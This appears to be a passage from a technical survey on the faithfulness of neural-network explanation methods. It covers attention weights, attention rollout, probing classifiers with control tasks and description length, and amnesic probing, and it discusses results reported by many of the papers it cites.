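Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, compared both kinds of method by removing the word or image region with the largest score and checking whether the network's confidence in its answer moved in the direction the score implied. They counted a violation if, for example, a word had a high positive score but removing it made the network more confident. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. The table shows the share of violations for attention alone and for three methods that combine attention with the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight.

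| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention times the gradient's sign | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention times the gradient's size | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the missing sign is a major cause of the violations, but the last row shows that it isn't the only one. Attention times the gradient's size is never negative either, yet it had far fewer violations than attention alone, apparently because it selects better words. Saliency methods had violations too. The rate for integrated gradients ranged from 4% on one network to 23% on another, so choosing a good method doesn't remove the need to test it on the network in question.

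### One attention head in a transformer

Each attention layer in a transformer contains several heads, which are separate attention mechanisms with their own weights. For position i, a head computes shares αᵢⱼ over all positions j and uses them to add up transformed vectors:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

The basic version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes 144 × 100 × 100, or 1.44 million, attention weights. Making a single heat map requires selecting or combining these weights.

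Even within one head, different sets of weights can give the same output. Suppose the transformed vectors of three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this happens in general when a text has at least two more tokens than the head's vectors have dimensions. In BERT, these vectors have 64 dimensions, so keeping the output fixed imposes at most 64 conditions on the weights. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 imposes one more. With 128 tokens, at least 63 degrees of freedom remain. The alternative weights give exactly the same output, rather than one within a tolerance of 0.01. There may be little or no room to change the weights only when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token.

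Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and called the rest effective attention. In the small example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. The third token therefore scores highest, although the head gave most weight to the second. The scores add up to 0.86, so they are no longer shares, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that restores proper shares. Both methods are conventions for choosing among equivalent weights.

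Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, because the head might never produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts alternative weights only if the head's own computation can produce them. Even unique weights can be unfaithful, since they can belong to vectors that contribute nothing.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) addressed this last problem by measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, instead of the weight alone. In the made-up example below, a head averages over the word "dreadful" and a separator, a marker BERT inserts between passages.

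| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Weighted vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.8 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| dreadful | 0.2 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.6) | 0.60 |

The separator has four times the weight of "dreadful", but the output, (0.08, 0.6), comes almost entirely from "dreadful".

Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives separators large attention weights, yet changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues analysed 992 Wikipedia passages and found that separators with higher weights tend to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gives frequent words shorter vectors, while its attention weights show no relation to word frequency. In a German-to-English translation network, the corrected lengths matched words between the two languages better than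 attention weights did.

Correcting attention for vector length would reveal a word's influence if the network hid it by lengthening the word's vector, but not if the network first moved the word's information elsewhere. The correction also ignores direction. The weighted vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0) are equally long, but they cancel when added. In the test by Liu and colleagues, attention corrected for vector length was among the worst methods, as was raw attention.

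### A mathematical comparison for one layer

Lopardo and colleagues worked out exactly how attention, gradients and a third method, LIME, differ on a transformer with a single layer. LIME deletes random sets of words, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the words' scores. With one head, the model's output is

f = Σₜ αₜ (w · vₜ)

where vₜ is the transformed vector of word t, called its value, and w contains the weights of the last layer. A word's attention weight is thus only one of two factors in its contribution. Suppose that one word has a weight of 0.6 and w · v = −2, and another has a weight of 0.4 and w · v = 5. Their contributions are −1.2 and 2, so the output is 0.8, which means "positive". Attention ranks the first word higher even though it counts against that answer.

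The gradient with respect to the vector of word t is

αₜ · [W_vᵀw + (w · (vₜ − v̄) / √d) · W_kᵀq]

W_v turns the word's vector into its value, and W_k turns the same vector into a key. The head compares the key with the query q, a list of d numbers, to set the attention weight. v̄ is the attention-weighted average of all the values. The first term in the brackets describes how changing the word changes its value, and the second describes how it changes the attention the word receives. Because αₜ multiplies both terms, attention and gradients tend to correlate in this model, but the gradient also depends on the last layer.

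For long documents, the LIME score of a word that occurs once is approximately

(3/2) · w · (αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ)

where the primes mark the values after a placeholder replaces the word. If w · vₜ is zero, the word's own term disappears from the score, however much attention the word receives. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful information than attention weights alone.

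The formulas support that conclusion for this model, but they also show that attention is informative when multiplied by the other factor. Lopardo and colleagues' model has only one layer, with no skip connections or additional nonlinear steps. They warn that the results may not carry over directly to deeper networks, where even the correlation between attention and the gradient may disappear.

### Following attention through many layers

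Attention layers also mix information from different words, as a BiLSTM encoder does. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, the original word at a position contributed less to that position's representation in deeper layers, although it usually remained the largest single contributor.

Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout as a remedy in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result with the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection that copies each position forward. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

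Âˡ = ½Aˡ + ½I,  rollout = Âᴸ · … · Â² · Â¹

Suppose that a text has two tokens, and that the first position's attention is (0.2, 0.8) in layer 1 and (0.9, 0.1) in layer 2. With the skip connection these become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.95, 0.05). If the second position's row in Â¹ is (0.3, 0.7), the rollout for the first position is

0.95 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.05 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.585, 0.415)

Judging by the last layer alone, the first token seems to matter nine times as much as the second, but with rollout they are nearly equal.

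Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each input token to a given position. The computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), both methods agree with gradient-based scores more closely than raw attention does. The survey also notes that rollout assumes tokens combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights. That assumption ignores the vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues had found to matter, as well as the nonlinear layers between the attention layers.

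Rollout also has no term for the predicted class, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives the same map for "cat" and "dog". Guided backpropagation shares this limitation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges the problem but still uses rollout, treating it as a close record of how information moves through an image transformer.

For models that generate text, the evidence is less favourable. *AtMan* (2023) reports an average precision of 23.1 for rollout on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention and observes the output. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for classifiers and the experimenters had to adapt it.

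Recent papers still disagree about what rollout measures. *GMAR* (2025) presents it as a way to measure how much input tokens influence an image transformer's final prediction. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" and "information flow" only for what the rollout formula describes, not for the exact changes in the transformer's hidden states.

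## Probing: what a classifier trained on representations can and cannot show

A probe is a trained classifier, which causes a difficulty that saliency maps and attention weights don't have. If a probe correctly predicts a word's part of speech, the network's representation may contain that information, or the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples. Even if the representation contains the information, the network may never use it. Researchers have argued about both possibilities since 2018.

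Accuracy alone answers neither question. Belinkov asks whether a probe accuracy of 87.8% is high or low, and the answer depends on what it is compared with. A researcher can compare it with the score from always giving the most frequent label, from a probe on simple word vectors, or from a separate network trained directly to predict the property. Comparisons with untrained networks have caused the most difficulty for probing.

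### Probing a network with random weights

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared how much grammar recurrent networks learn from different training tasks. They trained networks to translate, to predict the next word, to reproduce their input or to predict a neighbouring sentence, and used a network with random weights as a baseline. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a collection of newspaper articles.

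The table shows accuracy in percent for different amounts of probe training data. The first column of scores is for a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

| Probe training data | Most frequent tag | Random network, first layer | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, about 50,000 sentences | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the random network came within about three points of the best language model and beat every network trained to reproduce its input. With 1% of the data, it fell below the simple rule.

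A random network can do so well because it scrambles its input without erasing it. Each hidden state still depends on the current word and its neighbours, so a probe with enough examples can learn which hidden states go with which words, and which tags go with those words. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to name a nearby word from a single hidden state. Probes on the random networks did better than those on any of the trained ones. The trained networks' advantage in tagging therefore can't come from preserving the words better, and Zhang and Bowman concluded that training had taught the networks grammatical structure.

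Earlier work had found that probes predict parts of speech more accurately from the first layer of a translation network than from the second. The same was true of the random network, with 93.7% accuracy from the first layer and 90.5% from the second, so the difference may come from the architecture rather than from anything the network learned.

### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) directly measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, trained on 5.5 billion words.

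A control task replaces the real labels with random ones. Each distinct word gets one of the 45 tags at random, with probabilities that match the real tag frequencies, and keeps it wherever it appears. If "dog" gets the tag for a past-tense verb, every "dog" in the training and test sentences has that label. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorizing its label. It can only guess the labels of words missing from the training sentences.

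Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent. The selectivity of 4.2 in the third row differs by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the listed accuracies, probably because of rounding.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
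| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so most of the added capacity was useful only for memorizing. When the layer was cut to 10 units, the probe kept almost all its accuracy on real tags but lost 12 points on random ones.

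Hewitt and Liang repeated the test on a harder task, finding the word to which each word is grammatically attached. In "the dog barked", "dog" is attached to "barked". In the control version, each distinct word follows one rule in every sentence, which attaches it to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single table of weights, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, a selectivity of 6.6. (In the paper's text, this probe's selectivity is 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to a version with dropout.) A probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative.

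Hewitt and Liang advise researchers to report selectivity alongside accuracy and to prefer linear or bilinear probes, which were the most selective even after they tuned the others. If a property seems to need a more complex probe, as the grammatical links did, researchers can make the hidden layer smaller or penalize large weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably make them more selective. For part of speech, it lowered the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from 4.5 to 4.1.

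Considering selectivity can also change how layers compare. The table shows the linear probe's results for ELMo's two layers and for an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors.

| Representation | Part of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer predicts part of speech with 96.6% accuracy, slightly below a probe on the first layer and barely above one on the untrained network. Its accuracy on the control task, found by subtracting selectivity from part-of-speech accuracy, is only 65.2%, compared with 71.2% for the first layer and 75.7% for the untrained network. The second-layer probe therefore has less access to the identity of the word, and must get its 96.6% from something else. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative to the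 common view that the first layer represents part of speech better, but don't claim to have settled the matter.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel and his co-authors rejected the question of whether the probe reads the property or learns it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), they define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the property T and the representation R:

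I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the property, the average uncertainty about a word's tag before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct tag, is an upper bound on it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

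Suppose a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, so that H(T) is 1 bit. A simple probe gives every correct tag a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.32 bits, which shows that the representation contains at least 0.68 bits about the tag. A more complex probe gives every correct tag a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.07 bits, which raises the bound to 0.93 bits. Both bounds are valid, but the second is closer to the actual value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex it is.

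They then prove that one can learn nothing about the network from this quantity. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, because the representation is computed entirely from the sentence. If every sentence gets a different representation, no information is lost, because one could in principle recover the sentence from its representation. The representation then contains exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

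The proof doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a random network that gives every sentence a different representation. This is why a powerful probe can do so well on random hidden states. An encrypted newspaper also contains all the information in the original, but encrypting it doesn't identify the nouns and verbs. The claim that a representation "contains" part of speech is therefore true of almost any network and not very interesting.

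Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label and guesses the most common label for new words. A lookup table cannot fully solve a real tagging task, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

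An alternative is to compare the representation with a simplified version of itself that keeps only the identity of the word. The difference in information is the gain from context. For English part-of-speech tags, the initial uncertainty of 3.61 bits fell to 0.23 bits with representations from a multilingual BERT and to 0.39 bits with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. For grammatical relations, where context matters more, English had the largest gain of the eleven languages tested, at 12.2%.

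In six of the eleven languages, the estimated gain in part-of-speech information from using BERT instead of simpler word vectors was slightly negative, although the true gain cannot be negative. The researchers trained 50 candidate probes for each estimate and kept the best, but the probes had too little data to find everything in BERT that was easy to find in the simpler vectors. Even the best available probe's result therefore depends on how easily the probe can find a property with a given amount of data, as well as on how much information is there.

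The proof is correct, but it is a stronger argument against treating mutual information as the goal of probing than against probing itself. Most researchers wanted to know whether training had put a property into a form that later layers could easily use. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but do not provide one.

### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

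Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a measure of how easily a probe can learn labels from representations. In their example, Alice and Bob both have the representations of a text, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the representations have a clear relation to the labels, a probe soon learns it and Alice needs few bits, whereas if the relation is arbitrary, she has to spell out most of the labels.

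Their online code sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any help from a probe, which takes log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the second block, at a cost of −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gives probability p. After each block, they both train a new probe on everything sent so far. The total length is

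L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next block's correct labels.

The next table works this out for eight labels with two possible values, sent in three blocks. The probabilities are invented.

| Block | Number of labels | Probability of each correct label, real task | Bits | Probability of each correct label, control task | Bits |
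|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no probe yet | 2.00 | no probe yet | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| Total | 8 | | 2.94 | | 6.06 |

Without a probe, each set of labels would take 8 bits to encode. The two final probes, trained on all eight labels, could be equally accurate, but the code for the control task is twice as long because its probe needed more examples before it became useful.

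Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths are in kilobits. Sending the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Representation | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control task | Code, part of speech | Code, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before the first layer | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
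| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

For the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels still needed a code about 1.7 times as long. Voita and Titov go too far in saying that accuracy is wrong here and description length is right, because the two measure different things. The higher accuracy is real, since a vector that depends only on the word fully determines the word's random label but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The longer code shows that the probe had to learn the random labels word by word.

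They also tried a second code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, so a more complex probe makes the message longer. Training then removes units that add more to the message than they save in encoding the labels. The probes for real tags kept between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer, and those for random labels kept between 137 and 481. The two codes ranked the representations in the same order, which suggests that needing few examples and needing a small probe are signs of the same regularity. Description length therefore combines two earlier remedies in a single score: Zhang and Bowman's reduction of the training data and Hewitt and Liang's reduction of the probe's size.

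Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When the probe was trained from different random starting values, accuracy was sometimes higher on ELMo's first layer and sometimes on its second, but the code for the first layer was always shorter. In a version of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer was only slightly lower, at 95.7% compared with 97.8%, but the online code was 294 kilobits long instead of 192.

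A description length still depends on the kind of probe and the dataset, so it is useful for comparing representations but means little by itself. It also merges accuracy and complexity into one number. Pimentel, who had argued for using the best probe regardless of complexity, later co-wrote *Pareto Probing* (2020), which recommends reporting accuracy and complexity separately because a framework that ignores the trade-off "may be easily gamed". For example, a probe that labels every word a noun is as simple as possible, and one that memorizes a whole dictionary can be very accurate, but we learn little about the representation from either.

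### Whether the criteria agree

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile Hewitt and Liang with Pimentel and colleagues. They break a probe's average loss into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions q are from the true probabilities p. Since H(T) is fixed, a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits the true probabilities well. They conclude that the distinction between reading a property from the representation and learning it is valid after all.

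They then show that choosing a probe by its control task and choosing it by Pimentel's gain lead to almost the same error, if both are measured by loss instead of accuracy. The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which the representation usually reveals. The term neglected under this assumption is the same for all probes on one representation, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. It can change when comparing different representations, such as ELMo's layers.

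The experiments support the claim of equivalence much less than the abstract suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz tried more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish and reported that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations between them were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They described these as on par with two "very strong baselines", the correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion. Those were just as weak, between 0.06 and 0.18. Belinkov later described the criteria as almost equivalent "both theoretically and empirically", but only the theoretical equivalence has good support, and only for probes on the same representation.

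In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) identified a more basic problem with control tasks. Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe could learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this assumption on GPT-2, a small 12-layer language model, by replacing its weights with random ones. If the probe alone were responsible for its score on the control task, the score should have stayed the same.

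| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random labels, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random labels, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

For the probe with hidden layers, accuracy on the control task's random labels fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. Control-task accuracy therefore also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the representation. Low selectivity can mean that the probe is too powerful, or that the representation makes words easy to recognize. Hewitt and Liang had used this dependence to explain the difference between ELMo's layers, although they described the control task as a measure of the probe alone.

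The third method in the table, prompting, trains a sequence of artificial input vectors that makes GPT-2 answer the probing question itself. It had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained network, at 19.80 compared with 40.81 for the linear probe. But it did best on the test with random weights, because it extracted almost nothing from a network that had learned nothing (always giving the most frequent tag would score 12.58%). Li and colleagues trust the second result and consider prompting the more selective method. They acknowledge that this result could have another cause. The artificial vectors have to work through all the layers of the network, and the noise in a random network may prevent them from learning anything.

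The two controls therefore measure different things. A random network shows how much of a probe's score is possible without training the network. A control task shows how well the probe could score by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. Belinkov notes that control tasks, which assign random labels to individual words, are of little help when the property belongs to a whole sentence.

### Properties that the network had no reason to learn

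Even if a probe passes all these tests and the property is easy to extract, the network may not use it, just as a person can remember the colour of a book's cover without using it to understand the plot.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately created such a situation in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. Their networks performed natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. From a large dataset for this task, they selected only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network classify them. They trained a network on these pairs, froze it and trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense in new sentences. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses.

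They did the same with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, using only singular nouns. The table gives probe accuracy in percent for a BiLSTM that averages its hidden states. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Network trained on mixed pairs | Network trained on pairs without variation |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

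The probe detected tense almost equally well whether or not the network could have used it. The probe can't have done this by memorizing words, because the verbs or nouns that mark the property in its test sentences did not appear in its training sentences. On test pairs that were all in the past tense, the network trained only on such pairs did slightly better than the network trained on pairs that varied in tense, so the lack of variation had not hurt its performance.

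The program that sorted the sentences agreed with existing tense labels about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the "past" set. These few errors could have made tense slightly informative, but they are unlikely to explain why the two probe scores are nearly the same.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors. Ravichander and colleagues had used GloVe vectors, which are learned in advance from a large collection of text. When they trained the BiLSTM on the full dataset with random initial vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. A researcher who probed only the network with GloVe vectors might have mistakenly concluded that most of its information about tense came from training it to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

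Accuracy remained above 50% with random initial vectors, and in artificial datasets networks encoded even features that varied as pure noise. Training does not specifically push a network to erase harmless information. The experiment therefore shows that networks do not necessarily use the information they encode, but it does not show that they generally leave the information that probes find unused. The researchers tested only older kinds of network and left transformers to later work.

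### Removing a property and measuring the damage

If a network uses a property, removing that property should make the network perform worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They removed a property, such as part of speech, from the representations in BERT's last layer, then passed the result to the part of BERT that predicts the missing word.

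The removal uses probes. A linear probe finds a direction w in the space of representations that separates, say, nouns from verbs. Projection then removes the part of each representation h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

If h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w · h = 3 and w · w = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). Now w · h′ = 0, so the probe that used w can no longer use it to detect the property. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so the researchers train a new one on the altered representations, remove its direction as well, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most frequent label by more than one point. When there are more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label.

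Removing directions from the representations could hurt BERT's predictions regardless of what information is lost, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results for complete sentences, in which BERT can see the word it has to predict. Before any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

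| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Correct words after random removal | Correct words after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.50 | 585 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.34 | 264 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.53 | 133 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
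| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses information a probe can detect is for the 12 basic parts of speech. Removing them lowered its prediction accuracy by 32 points, whereas removing as many random directions lowered it by less than 5. A probe found phrase boundaries with over 83% accuracy, but removing them slightly improved the predictions. BERT may already have used them in earlier layers, so this result shows only that it doesn't need them at the last step.

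The paper's conclusion about grammatical relations is too strong. It counts them among the properties that are important for predicting words, because removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points. But this meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations, which leaves little information of any kind. Removing that many dimensions at random lowered accuracy by almost 82 points. The remaining difference of about five points is weak evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations in particular.

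A second control checks whether removing a property also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as additional numbers and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 97.26% for the basic parts of speech but only to 73.78% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other useful information. The control is lenient, because retraining with the extra labels improved even the unaltered model by three to four points.

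Predicting a visible word is also an odd test for a model that learned to fill in hidden ones. When the researchers hid the word, BERT's accuracy was about 57% before anything was removed. Removing the basic parts of speech lowered it to 33.28%, compared with 54.55% for removing random directions, so the part-of-speech finding held. Removing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 820 directions, which is more than the representation has dimensions, so nothing was left after either kind of removal. Accuracy was 4.67% in both cases, and we can't learn anything about grammatical relations from the comparison.

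Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing a property. Elazar and colleagues take this as evidence that a successful probe doesn't show what a model uses. With only six properties, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test was unlikely to detect a moderate relation. The case of phrase boundaries is better evidence for their point.

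The method has two further limits. First, it removes only what a linear probe can find. If noun and verb vectors both pointed in all directions but noun vectors were shorter, a linear probe would do little better than guessing, while a later layer could still tell them apart by length. A lack of damage therefore doesn't prove that BERT didn't need the property, because some of it may have survived. Second, the method also removes anything correlated with the property. A word's position in the sentence is related to its grammatical role, so deleting one partly deletes the other, and damage alone doesn't show which of them BERT needed.

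### From finding a property to showing its use

A network doesn't necessarily use a property that is easy to extract from its representations, but ease of extraction and use may be related. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the shorter a property's description length, the more the network's predictions tended to be consistent with that property. He also cites Tamkin and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the layers where a probe does best are not always the ones that matter most when a network is trained further on the same task. A short description length is therefore a reason to suspect that a network uses a property, but confirming this still requires an intervention.

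The results for grammatical relations show that an intervention needs its own controls. The evidence that BERT uses information about the 12 parts of speech is convincing because a linear probe found that information, removing it damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did, and restoring the labels repaired the damage. Even this evidence shows only that BERT's last step depends on information closely tied to part of speech. It doesn't show how earlier layers computed that information, or that BERT divides words into the same 12 classes as the linguists who wrote the labels.

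## How the methods spread before they were tested

Researchers used saliency maps, attention weights and probes as explanations for two to four years before anyone published a controlled test of them. Technical difficulty does not explain the delay. Adebayo and colleagues describe their randomization tests as easy to implement, and they cite a 2011 study of networks with random weights, which came two years before Simonyan and colleagues drew saliency maps for deep image networks.

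### From first use to first challenge

Researchers used gradients as explanations before 2013. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by David Baehrens and colleagues, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, among their sources for the idea. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in a 2014 paper as a way to improve translation. Jain and Wallace list six papers that claim attention makes models interpretable, the earliest of which, by Kelvin Xu and colleagues, dates from 2015. The earliest probing studies that Belinkov names also date from 2015, and a year later Shi, Padhi and Knight used probes to study what a translation network had learned about grammar.

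In the table below, a controlled challenge is an experiment that changes something known, such as the input encoding or the network's weights, and checks whether the explanation responds as it should. The dates are the earliest these critics and surveys give, so earlier examples may exist.

| Method | First use | First claim to explain | First controlled challenge | Years from claim to challenge |
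|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps of deep image networks | 2013, Simonyan and colleagues | 2013, the same paper | 2017, Kindermans and colleagues | 4 |
| Attention weights | 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues | 2015, Xu and colleagues | 2019, Jain and Wallace | 4 |
| Probes | 2015, Köhn; Gupta and colleagues | 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight | 2018, Zhang and Bowman | 2 |

The gaps depend on where we start counting and what we count as a challenge. For saliency maps, the gap grows to five years if the first real challenge was the randomization test of 2018, and to eight if we also count from Baehrens and colleagues. For probes, it grows to three years if the control tasks of 2019 were the first proper test. Probing probably got its controls sooner, but a difference of a year or two across three cases is weak support for a theory.

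It is harder to tell how widely each method had spread by a given date. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites nine papers that applied saliency methods to medical images. Five of them appeared in 2016 or 2017, before the randomization tests existed. In 2019, Jain and Wallace described attention as "near-ubiquitous" in neural language processing, but many networks used it only to improve accuracy. None of these critics counted how often researchers presented a method's output as an explanation.

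The evidence on why these methods spread is limited. Showing that attractive pictures made saliency maps popular, for example, would require comparing how fast attractive and unattractive methods of similar quality spread. The critics instead rely on what researchers wrote about their own choices, which is useful evidence but not enough to separate one cause from another.

### Maps judged by eye

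Adebayo and colleagues write that "visual appeal on image data" often guided the development of saliency methods. The best evidence is in *SmoothGrad* (2017), where, as Chaszczewicz points out, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues wrote that "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation of sensitivity maps". They therefore followed earlier papers and judged the maps by eye.

Leavitt and Morcos explain why judging explanations by eye is risky. A striking picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding even if it misrepresents the network. Researchers can also inspect only a few examples this way, and may unintentionally pick ones that suit them. Leavitt and Morcos write that saliency methods that mostly highlight edges gave "the answer we wanted to hear regardless of whether or not it was true".

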